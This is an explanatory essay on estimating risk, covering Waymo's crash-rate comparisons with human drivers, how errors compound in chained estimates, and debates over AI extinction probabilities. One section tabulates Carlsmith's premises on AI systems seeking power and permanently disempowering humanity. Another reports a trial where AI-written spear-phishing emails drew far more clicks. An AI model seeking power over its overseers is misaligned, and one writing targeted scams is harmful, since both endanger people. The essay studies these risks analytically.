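By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. On its safety website, Waymo multiplies those miles by the rate at which human drivers crash in the same places, then subtracts its own crashes. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the human rate is about 0.21 per million miles, so human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes. Waymo's cars had about 3, which is 55 fewer.

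Waymo publishes the differences and percentages in this table, and the other figures follow from them approximately.

| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Difference | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 55 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 357 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 841 | 82% |

The counts include crashes that were someone else's fault. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* quotes Waymo's claim to be "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver", which fits only the first row. For the other two outcomes, human drivers crash between five and six times as often as Waymo's cars.

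The human rate comes from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo then adjusts it for where in each city its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 0.4 serious crashes per million miles downtown and 0.1 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 0.16. If Waymo does 70% of its driving downtown, the fair human rate for comparison is 0.31, almost twice as high. The adjustment is sensible but assumes that Waymo's cars and other drivers face similar conditions within each area. Crash rates are higher late at night, for example, and Waymo can't adjust for that because human mileage data are annual averages.

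Waymo also adjusts the human rate of injury crashes to include those that nobody reports to the police. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, estimates that these make up 32% of the total, so Waymo divides the reported rate by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. Without this adjustment, the estimated number of injury crashes human drivers would have had falls from 1,024 to about 700, and the estimated reduction falls from 82% to 74%. Waymo doesn't adjust the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments this way, so it probably underestimates those two reductions slightly.

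Waymo says it designed its method to comply with the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist. Under the checklist, researchers should reconcile the different rules for reporting crashes and give crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. Miles per crash can mislead because going from 250,000 to 500,000 halves the number of crashes over a given distance, while the same increase from 750,000 to 1 million removes only a quarter. Following the checklist makes a comparison fairer, but the comparison is still not a randomised trial.

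### Chance and errors in the human crash rate

Three crashes is a small number, so chance could have affected it. The 95% confidence interval for a count of 3 runs from about 0.6 to 8.8. Compared with the 58 crashes expected, that is a reduction of 85% to 99%, or 49 to 57 crashes avoided. Chance hardly affects the human rate, which comes from billions of miles of driving.

But the human rate could be wrong for other reasons. If Waymo's estimate were 30% too high, human drivers would have had about 45 serious crashes, and Waymo would have avoided about 42 instead of 55. That is a bigger change than chance is likely to produce, yet the estimated reduction in serious crashes would only fall from 95% to 93%. An error of this size would therefore matter little to a city deciding whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers, but it would greatly affect a count of the injuries they have prevented.

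Missing records could also change the result. Waymo uses police reports to decide whether an injury was serious, and lists a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Three additional serious crashes would double its count from three to six and lower the reduction to 90%.

### The insurers' study

Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, said in January that he hadn't seen any unbiased, transparent analysis of driverless cars' safety (Zipper 2026, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*). Six months later the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US car insurers, released a study that partly addresses his complaint.

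In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) began with the crash reports that driverless-car companies filed from 2021 to 2024. These include many scrapes that no ordinary driver would report. They removed duplicates and incidents that weren't crashes on public roads, then read the descriptions of the remaining 736. For each, they asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered yes or maybe for 159.

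Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, over about 50 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 203 over the same distance, at their rate for the same urban areas, so Waymo had 68% fewer (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Waymo had 14 injury crashes and human drivers would have had about 74, a reduction of 81% (68% to 89%). The overall human rate gives Los Angeles far more weight than Waymo's driving would, but weighting each city by Waymo's miles still gives reductions of 67% and 79%.

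Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective. The researchers counted 159 reportable crashes and suggest that this is, if anything, too high, because the reports mention police involvement in only 68% of the crashes they were sure about. But their percentages imply that police were involved in about 180 of the 736 incidents. Police may be more likely to attend a crash when one of the cars has no driver. Even if the study did undercount Waymo's crashes by the same proportion, the reduction would still be about 64%.

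The two analyses differ most in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles there, while Waymo's website uses 6.71. Allowing for unreported crashes would raise Teoh's figure only to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, since Teoh's figure covers a wide urban area that includes Oakland, and Waymo's is weighted mostly toward the streets its taxis use.

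About 500 of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo says it avoided were in San Francisco. With a human rate of 1.9, the San Francisco number would fall to about 100, and the total for all cities to about 440. Waymo's rate is probably more accurate for the streets where its cars drive, but nobody outside the company seems to have checked the adjustment in detail. Even the lower total would mean about 70% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

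The types of crash also suggest a real difference in driving. If the human rate were simply too high, every type of crash would appear to fall by about the same proportion. Waymo instead reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. A careful driver can avoid hitting the car in front but has less control over the car behind. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a study of all US driverless-car operators, found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times it was hit from behind. Among human-driven cars, the two were equally common.

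The IIHS study relies on Waymo for its mileage figures, so it is less independent than it looks. No other company publishes enough mileage for a comparison, so nobody can calculate crash rates for Tesla's or Zoox's driverless taxis. David Harkey, the institute's president, warned that data collection "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion", according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Some companies had blacked out whole crash descriptions, and the researchers doubt that anyone can keep reading crash descriptions by hand as fleets grow. They want the government to require every company to report its mileage by month and place. Waymo told Axios that it supports stronger reporting requirements.

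### Empty cars

A driverless taxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car. Jang found that 28% of driverless cars' crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. When the driverless car had a passenger, 44% of crashes injured someone. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity.

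If all of Waymo's cars had carried passengers, its injury crashes might have been about 1.6 times as common (44% divided by 28%). The 82% reduction would then be about 72%. This estimate is rough, because cars with passengers may take different routes and drive at different times than cars without them.

Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes also fell by 82%. That is good evidence that its cars have fewer severe crashes, not just fewer people in them. Empty cars still affect injury counts. A crash that hurts nobody because the car is empty is better than one that hurts a driver, but the empty car might not have been on the road if a person had been driving.

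### Which drivers to compare with

Waymo uses all drivers as its baseline, including those who are drunk or looking at their phones, because it wants to know how its service changes the roads as they are. A passenger who would otherwise have driven home sober needs a different baseline, such as sober drivers.

Suppose impaired or distracted drivers do a tenth of the driving but have half of the 58 serious crashes. The other drivers would then have 29 crashes over nine tenths of the miles, or about 32 if they drove all of them. Waymo's 3 crashes would still be 91% fewer than that, but Waymo would have avoided 29 crashes instead of 55. These proportions are invented, and real ones are hard to find because nobody records how many miles drunk people drive. Waymo compares its cars with a model of an alert, sober driver in simulations, but it hasn't produced a crash rate for such drivers.

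Newer cars are another possible baseline. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. This implies that the newer human-driven cars had about 20% fewer claims than average, so the age of ordinary cars explains little of Waymo's advantage.

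Professional drivers may be the most natural comparison for Waymo, which runs a taxi service, but Waymo says there are no public data on their crashes and miles across a wide range of outcomes. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) was an early attempt at the comparison, using records from Uber and other ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco. It found that Waymo had fewer crashes per mile than those drivers over about a million miles, while Cruise, a rival company owned by General Motors, had significantly more. Most of the crashes were probably minor, and a million miles is too few to draw conclusions about serious injuries. But the difference between the two companies is a reason not to assume that Waymo's record applies to driverless cars in general.

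### Why deaths are harder to count

In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes a 2016 RAND calculation that driverless cars would have to travel hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. Measuring deaths takes so many miles because fatal crashes are rare even with human drivers.

Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, works through the simplest case, assuming that human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles with no fatal crashes to show, at the usual 95% confidence level, that it is no worse than human drivers. The same reasoning explains why it takes about 300 failures with no successes to rule out a 1% success rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fatal crash rate 20% lower than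 that of human drivers, researchers would need about 18 billion miles.

In *Waymo's Misleading Claim of Saving Lives* (2024), Koopman objected to Waymo's statement that its cars were "already reducing traffic injuries and fatalities". The study behind that statement covered 7.1 million miles, over which human drivers would have had about 0.07 fatal crashes, so even perfect cars could have prevented only about that many. Waymo had written in its own paper that the data supported no conclusion about deaths.

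In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman then estimated that, at 50,000 rides a week, Waymo would need about 20 years without a death to show statistically that it matched human drivers. The fleet has since grown quickly and had covered almost 300 million miles by June 2026. But it has been involved in fatal crashes, so a test that requires zero deaths no longer works. If there had been only two such crashes, Waymo would need about 630 million miles to pass an equivalent test.

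Both of those crashes happened before Waymo reached 127 million miles in September 2025. In one, a speeding driver hit a line of cars waiting at a traffic light, including a Waymo, and killed someone in another car. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and a different car then hit and killed him.

Zipper reported a researcher's calculation that these two crashes gave Waymo a higher death rate than American drivers, who average about 80 million miles per death. In *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, a reply published in The Argument, Kelsey Piper pointed out that the comparison mixes two ways of counting. If two cars each drive 100,000 miles and then collide, killing one person, the pair has driven 200,000 miles per death, but each car has driven only 100,000 miles per fatal crash. Zipper's article used the first method for human drivers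 and the second for Waymo.

The table shows how much the results for 127 million miles depend on the method. The third row uses human crashes from the IIHS study, and the last uses Koopman's method of dividing each death equally among the vehicles involved.

| Method | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths for human drivers, fatal crashes for Waymo | 1.6 | 2 |
| Fatal crashes per vehicle, national rate | 2.3 | 2 |
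| Fatal crashes per vehicle, Waymo's urban areas | 2.8 | 2 |
| Deaths divided among the vehicles involved | 1.6 | 0.47 |

Only the mismatched comparison makes Waymo look worse than human drivers. The consistent comparisons don't establish whether it is better or worse. With two fatal crashes where human drivers would have had 2.8, the confidence interval runs from about 90% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers to about 2.6 times as many.

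Waymo's later data, which cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026, include about three crashes that caused serious injury or death. Unless a police report is still missing, Waymo's cars had therefore been in at most three fatal crashes. Human drivers would have had about six over the same distance, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time.

Piper agrees that the deaths are too few to support a conclusion, and argues that injuries and airbag deployments are a better guide. They are a reasonable proxy, since most causes of serious crashes also cause fatal ones, but they could overstate the reduction in deaths. Very roughly one in ten serious crashes among human drivers is fatal, while for Waymo it appears to be at least two of three. Those numbers are tiny, and Waymo doesn't seem to have caused either death, but they show that a 95% reduction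 in serious crashes need not mean a 95% reduction in fatal ones.

Frequent software updates make the problem worse. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after each major update, because a new version could be more dangerous than the last. If Waymo did this every 50 million miles, human drivers would have about 190 injury crashes and 11 serious ones over the same distance, enough to detect a large change. They would have only about one fatal crash, so no period would provide enough data to compare deaths.

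### Replaying fatal crashes

Simulation lets researchers study fatal crashes without waiting for more of them. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in place of one of the drivers. Waymo reported that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

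This simulation is a direct attempt to find out what would have happened, and it covers deaths instead of a proxy. The result for drivers who started crashes is plausible because Waymo's cars don't drink and are designed to obey the speed limit. The other result depends on more assumptions, because once the simulated car brakes or swerves, other road users might react differently than they did in the real crash, and the researchers have to decide how.

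The larger limitation is that the replays include only crashes that human drivers had, so they miss crashes that only a driverless car would have. In 2023 a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. A replay of old human crashes would probably never have produced that sequence. Suppose an area has 100 fatal crashes and driverless cars avoid 90 of them in replays. If the cars also caused 20 new ones, there would be 30 fatal crashes, a reduction of 70% rather than 90%.

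Replays are therefore better at showing how a driverless car could prevent deaths than at estimating how many it would prevent overall. Waymo describes the Chandler results as evidence of "tremendous potential", and they could not support a much stronger claim.

### From crashes avoided to lives saved nationwide

In a New York Times op-ed quoted by Schneier, a neurosurgeon noted that more than 39,000 people died on American roads in a year. He compared Waymo's results to a medical trial that doctors stop early because the treatment works so well that withholding it would be wrong, and called for a rapid expansion of driverless cars. The evidence is weaker than this comparison implies, because doctors in such a trial assign patients to the treatment at random and later give it to similar patients.

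It is easy to turn Waymo's percentages into a national figure. If driverless cars did all the driving and cut deaths by 80%, they would save about 31,000 lives a year. But this requires several assumptions that Waymo's own estimate does not:

- Deaths fall as much as injuries do.
- The cars are just as safe on freeways, on rural roads and in snow, although the published comparisons cover city streets in places with little snow.
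- Other companies' cars are as safe as Waymo's, and future software is as safe as today's.
- People don't travel more because the cars are convenient.
- Passengers would otherwise have gone by car, and not by bus or train.

Extra travel affects even the estimate for Waymo's existing fleet. The figure of 55 serious crashes avoided assumes that human drivers would have driven all 271.3 million miles. According to Zipper, about half of Waymo's miles in California are without passengers. Human-driven taxis also travel empty between fares, but private cars mostly don't. If only half of Waymo's miles replaced human driving, human drivers would have had about 29 serious crashes instead of 58, and Waymo would have avoided 26. The number of injury crashes avoided would fall from 841 to about 330.

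Zipper gives an example in which driverless cars are 20% safer and total driving grows by 30%. Crashes then rise by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). If the cars were 80% safer, crashes would fall by 74% despite the same growth in driving. Extra travel could therefore cancel the benefit of slightly safer cars, but probably not of cars as safe as Waymo's appear to be.

Whether Waymo's service adds injury crashes depends on how much of its driving is extra, meaning that it doesn't replace human driving. Its cars have about 67 injury crashes per 100 million miles, as many as human drivers have in 18 million miles. The service would therefore add injury crashes if each 100 million of its miles replaced fewer than 18 million human ones, and it is hard to believe that so much of its driving is extra. Waymo's own reply to this concern is that its service could increase crashes only if it raised overall driving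 by more than 80%. That isn't quite the right test, but the company's conclusion seems right for injuries.

Trains and buses are much safer than cars, so a person who takes a Waymo instead of a train adds risk even if the Waymo is far safer than a human driver. Piper accepts this point in The Argument but thinks it belongs in a separate discussion, because the effects on public transport are much less certain than the cars' safety record. Leaving it out is fair when comparing a Waymo with another car, but anyone who claims that Waymo saves lives has to count the passengers who switch from public transport.

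City crash totals can't yet show whether driverless cars prevent crashes. In 2024 Waymo drove 13.5 million miles in San Francisco, and people drove about 10.5 billion on similar roads in the wider urban area. Even if every Waymo mile had replaced a human one and been free of crashes, total crashes would have fallen by only about 0.1%, far less than they vary from year to year.

### Deaths blamed on delay

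If driverless cars save lives, a rule that delays them may lead to more deaths. Waymo cites a RAND study, evidently *The Enemy of Good* (2017), that compared releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones. The study found that releasing them earlier could prevent more harm.

An invented example shows what such a result depends on. Suppose a country has 40,000 road deaths a year and driverless cars could do a tenth of the driving. Cars that are 10% safer would save 400 lives a year, and cars that are 90% safer would save 3,600. If the better cars will be ready in five years anyway, releasing the first ones now saves 2,000 lives in the meantime. But if the early release causes a public backlash that delays the better cars by one year, 3,200 more people die in that year, for a net loss of 1,200 lives.

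Releasing driverless cars early could cause a backlash that delays better ones. Teoh and colleagues note that two notorious crashes, an Uber test car's in 2018 and Cruise's in 2023, reduced public confidence and shut down both programmes. But an early release might also bring better cars sooner, because companies learn from driving on real roads. A model's estimate of prevented harm depends on which of these effects its authors assume.

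The harm from delaying a single service is much easier to estimate. Suppose a city makes Waymo wait a year, in which its cars would have driven 10 million miles. At the average rates on Waymo's website, and if every mile would have replaced human driving, the delay leads to about 31 additional injury crashes, two of them serious. Human drivers would have about 0.2 fatal crashes over those miles, so the delay could cause at most that many. If only half the miles would have replaced human driving, the delay leads to about 12 additional injury crashes, one of them serious. These injuries are a good reason for the city not to delay without cause, but they do little to support claims of mass deaths.

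The estimate also assumes that the cars would be on the road if not for the rule. But a company may have too few cars or need more time to prepare for a new city. If Waymo couldn't have started that year anyway, the rule didn't delay it.

Zipper argues that cities have cheaper ways to prevent deaths, such as speed cameras, protected bike lanes and devices that stop drivers from speeding. He fears politicians will use the promise of driverless cars as an excuse to delay these measures. Piper replies that Waymo costs taxpayers nothing, so a city can allow it and build bike lanes too. That seems right for a city that only has to give permission. Zipper's concern matters more for national projections, because safer streets would leave fewer deaths for driverless cars to prevent. If other measures had already cut road deaths from 39,000 to 20,000 a year, an 80% reduction from driverless cars would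 save 16,000 people instead of about 31,000.

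## How far a chain of assumptions can be trusted

A national projection of the lives driverless cars would save multiplies Waymo's results by several uncertain assumptions, and the ransomware model multiplies twelve uncertain inputs. Any of these numbers can be wrong, and the errors compound when the numbers are multiplied.

### How errors grow

Suppose an estimate is the product of six numbers, and the true value of each is very likely within a factor of 3 of the best guess. If the best guess for one number is 30, its true value is very likely between 10 and 90. If all six guesses are a third of the true values, the estimate is too low by a factor of 3⁶, or 729.

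Independent errors widen the range less than errors that all go the same way, because guesses that are too high partly offset guesses that are too low. If *n* factors are each known to within a factor of *k*, their product is known to within a factor of *k*^√*n* when the errors are independent, and *k*^*n* when they all go the same way. With independent errors, six factors each known to within a factor of 3 give a product known to within a factor of 3^√6, or about 15.

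The table applies this to an estimate of $1 million. In the middle row, each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, so they tend to go in the same direction.

| How the six errors are related | Product known to within a factor of | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 15 | $68,000 to $15 million |
| Partly correlated | 150 | $6,500 to $150 million |
| All in the same direction | 729 | $1,400 to $729 million |

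In most real chains, the errors in the assumptions are probably partly correlated. An expert who thinks AI is more capable than it is will overestimate how many criminals use it, how often they succeed and how much they steal. A published range that treats the inputs as independent is therefore likely to be too narrow.

The factors also rarely contribute equally to the uncertainty. If one factor is known to within a factor of 10 and the other five to within 1.5, the product is known to within about 12. Knowing those five perfectly would only reduce the 12 to 10, so research on them would add little.

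### Why critics reject probabilities of extinction

Some critics think certain estimates aren't worth making, at least for governments. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay for their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider how a forecaster could justify a probability of human extinction from AI.

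One way to estimate a probability is to count similar cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group called a reference class. Human extinction caused by AI has no reference class. People have proposed animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, but neither helps to predict whether anyone will lose control of a superintelligent machine.

A tested theory can make up for a lack of cases. Scientists can estimate how often an asteroid large enough to cause a global catastrophe hits Earth, because they have records of thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond to it.

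Without cases or a theory, a forecaster has only her judgement, and forecasters' judgements differ widely. In a tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

A good forecasting record wouldn't settle who is right. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that if the two forecast different events, it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the better one to be 95% likely to get the better score under a common scoring rule. If both forecast the same events, about 100,000 would be enough, of which roughly 1,000 would have a true probability below 1%. Weather forecasters may have records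 that long, but nobody has one for events that resemble an AI catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it. They accept that there are reasons the estimates could be too low but find them less persuasive.

The usual reply is that governments have to decide something. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on when they warned against the launch. It argues that rough and contested probabilities are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is one of the options. Narayanan and Kapoor also judge the probability of an event with no reference class when they claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the essay.

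Another reader's comment raises a problem that the reply doesn't solve. An estimate of asteroid risk has a clear baseline, which is what happens if nobody tries to deflect the asteroid. It is hard to say what "no precautions" would mean for AI, because AI poses no risk unless people build it, and companies make their systems controllable partly because customers want that. A 10% chance of catastrophe is therefore not yet a counterfactual estimate, and a government can't use it to work out how much any particular policy would help.

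The critics are right that a number deserves no authority on its own, and that a policy that makes sense at a probability of 1% but not at 0.01% needs better support than these forecasts provide. Their argument is much weaker against estimates of ordinary crime or road accidents, which can be based on past cases. They also see a role for forecasts of AI's benchmark scores and economic effects, because people can check those within a few years.

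### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has warned that splitting a claim into many steps can make it look much less likely than it is, a mistake he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that people find middling probabilities reasonable, so they don't notice a slight underestimate at every step, even though the product ends up tiny. If six steps each have a 95% chance, all six will happen 74% of the time. A cautious person who gives each step 80% will estimate the chance of all six at 26%.

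Treating related steps as independent can cause an even larger error. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and each of six steps towards disaster has a 90% chance if it is hard and a 30% chance if it is easy. Each step on its own then has a 60% chance, and multiplying six of these gives about 5%. The right answer is the average of 0.9⁶ and 0.3⁶, which is about 27%. Anyone who has seen the first five steps happen should conclude that AI is almost certainly hard to control and give the sixth step a chance of about 90%. People find it difficult to imagine being that surprised by the first five steps and then to estimate the sixth.

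The best-known estimate of this kind comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the foundation Open Philanthropy. He asked how likely it is that AI systems will seek power and cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by 2070. He split the claim into six premises and estimated each on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same premises to superforecasters, and Carlsmith published their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

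| Premise, if those above it are true | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People can build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand power | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
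| They permanently take power from nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six, multiplied | 5% | 0.2% |

By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Small changes to the premises are enough to do that, since raising each of the first five figures by about 15% (so that 40% becomes 46% and 65% becomes 75%) doubles the result. When he tried low and high values for every premise, his results ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

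The superforecasters' answers are consistent with the fallacy. Their overall estimate of the probability that all six premises were true was 1%, five times the product of their separate answers. But the answers in the table are medians, and the median forecaster on one premise may be an outlier on another, so the product may not match what any one person believed. We therefore can't tell from these figures how much of the gap came from faulty reasoning.

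To check his estimate, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with only three premises and again got about 5%, though he conceded that he was by then used to thinking in terms of six. He also noted that a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false, for instance if people released a dangerous system by accident, and he would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. Using fewer premises can also mislead, because a single broad premise can contain several unstated steps that all have to happen.

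Counting separate routes to the same outcome can push an estimate too high. Someone who lists ten independent ways for AI to cause a disaster and gives each a 10% chance will conclude that the chance of at least one is 65%. If the right figure for each is 1%, the chance of at least one is just under 10%. Adding more routes can raise the estimate to almost any level, just as splitting a claim into more steps can lower it.

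In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, but he thinks that combining uncertain steps into an average is misleading when the uncertainty in each step covers several orders of magnitude. With six independent factors, each known to within a factor of 3, the average of the product is about 2.6 times the median, because a few very high outcomes pull it up. The median is a better guide to what the world is probably like, but a developer comparing a safeguard's cost with the expected loss needs the average, because it includes the rare high outcomes that the safeguard is meant to prevent.

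A forecaster can check a step-by-step estimate by also estimating the final probability directly. If the two answers differ by a factor of five, at least one of them contains a mistake, and the forecaster will probably learn more from looking for it than from either estimate.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Even someone who gets every step right on her own assumptions can be wrong because an assumption is. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk calculation only gives the probability of an event if the argument behind it is sound. If *X* is the event and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

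P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The chance that the report is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million. This makes the total probability about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

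A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, too low an estimate. One analysis cited by Ord and colleagues estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though these mistakes can be fatal.

An estimate can also be wrong because its model leaves something out, and checking the arithmetic won't reveal that. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats it.

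The main example in *Probing the Improbable* is the fear that a particle collider could destroy the Earth. A safety analysis for a collider at Brookhaven put one such risk below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk. Two researchers found a flaw after the collider had been running for five years. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but nobody would be here to notice if it had been destroyed. Their corrected limit was lower, at one in a trillion per year, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't necessarily mean the danger was greater.

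*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to a physicist's remark that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to justify so small a number.

AI developers face a milder version of the problem. The $10 million safeguard against a $10 billion loss is worth buying if the probability of the loss is above 0.1%. A developer whose analysis gives 0.01% would decide against it. But if she thinks there is a 5% chance that her analysis is badly wrong, and a 3% chance of the loss if it is, the overall probability is about 0.16% and she should buy the safeguard.

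Allowing for the chance that an argument is unsound makes little difference to larger probabilities. If Carlsmith's argument had a 20% chance of being unsound, and the risk were 2% in that case, his 5% estimate would become 4.4%. The correction is therefore mainly a reason to distrust very low estimates of risk.

Ord and colleagues argue that this would not forbid everything. Although no argument can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, they say that nobody can describe how it would, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous. A more serious objection is that the probability of disaster if the argument fails is itself a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that no model can calculate the chance that it is wrong, and Ord and colleagues agree that people have very little idea what value to use.

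Researchers can add arguments that don't share the same weakness. A later safety analysis for the LHC first argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate. If they didn't, cosmic rays (fast particles from space) would also make stable ones. The collider's black holes could be dangerous while the natural ones were harmless only if black holes quickly shed their electric charge, which current physics suggests they can't do. Finally, the analysis argued that even stable, neutral black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed certain stars that still exist. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. The same is true of arguments that an AI model is safe, but only if they are independent. Two arguments that rely on the same benchmark would fail together if the benchmark missed a dangerous ability.

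### Estimating losses from AI-written scams

A small example shows how measurement can improve a chain and where it stops helping. Suppose someone wants to know how much money Americans lose each year because scammers use AI to write their emails. A simple formula is

added losses = messages sent × extra success rate × loss per victim.

The extra success rate is the additional share of recipients who lose money because AI wrote the message. Before relying on the answer, it helps to mark each input as measured, borrowed from a related setting or guessed.

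| Input | Low | Best estimate | High | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages reaching an inbox each year | 2 million | 10 million | 50 million | Guessed |
| Extra success rate | 0.003% | 0.1% | 3% | Guessed |
| Loss per victim | $370 | $1,100 | $3,300 | Borrowed |

The loss per victim comes from the FBI's figures for 2025. *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (Strozniak, 2026) lists 191,561 complaints about phishing and spoofing (messages that trick people by posing as someone they trust) and $215 million in losses, or about $1,100 per complaint. This figure is a stand-in because it covers all such scams, whether a person or an AI wrote them, and because some people who complained presumably lost nothing.

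Multiplying the best estimates gives $11 million a year. If the errors are independent, the product could be off by a factor of about 50 in either direction, which gives a range of about $200,000 to $550 million a year.

Measuring the extra success rate would reduce the uncertainty most. Knowing it exactly, while the other inputs stayed uncertain, would reduce the factor of 50 to 7. Knowing only the number of messages would reduce it to 36, and knowing only the loss per victim would reduce it to 43.

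### Replacing a guess with a trial

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues ran a suitable trial for *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). They randomly divided 101 volunteers, mostly recruited around universities, into four groups and sent them emails containing a link. Of those who got an ordinary scam email, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% of those who got an email that an AI system had written after researching them online.

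That is a difference of 42 percentage points. With about 25 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 19 to 65 points. But not every click leads to a loss. If every extra click cost someone $1,100, sending 10 million messages would add $4.6 billion in losses, more than 20 times what Americans reported losing to all phishing and spoofing in 2025.

The trial can therefore replace only part of the guess about the extra success rate, because the other part, the share of people who lose money after clicking, is still unmeasured.

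| Input | Low | Best estimate | High | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages reaching an inbox each year | 2 million | 10 million | 50 million | Guessed |
| Extra clicks | 19% | 42% | 65% | Measured |
| Clickers who lose money | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | Guessed |
| Loss per victim | $370 | $1,100 | $3,300 | Borrowed |

The best estimate is now $46 million, with a range of about $2 million to $1 billion. It is uncertain by a factor of about 22 in either direction, down from 50. The top of the range has still risen, because the original guess for the success rate was too low if 1% of clickers lose money. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 1% figure.

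The measured click rate may also not apply to the public. Heiding and colleagues measured it among volunteers who had told them where they studied or worked and had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails. Strangers may be more suspicious, and spam filters would stop some of the messages. If the true difference for the public were 4 percentage points instead of 42, the estimate would drop to about $4 million, well below the range implied by the trial's confidence interval.

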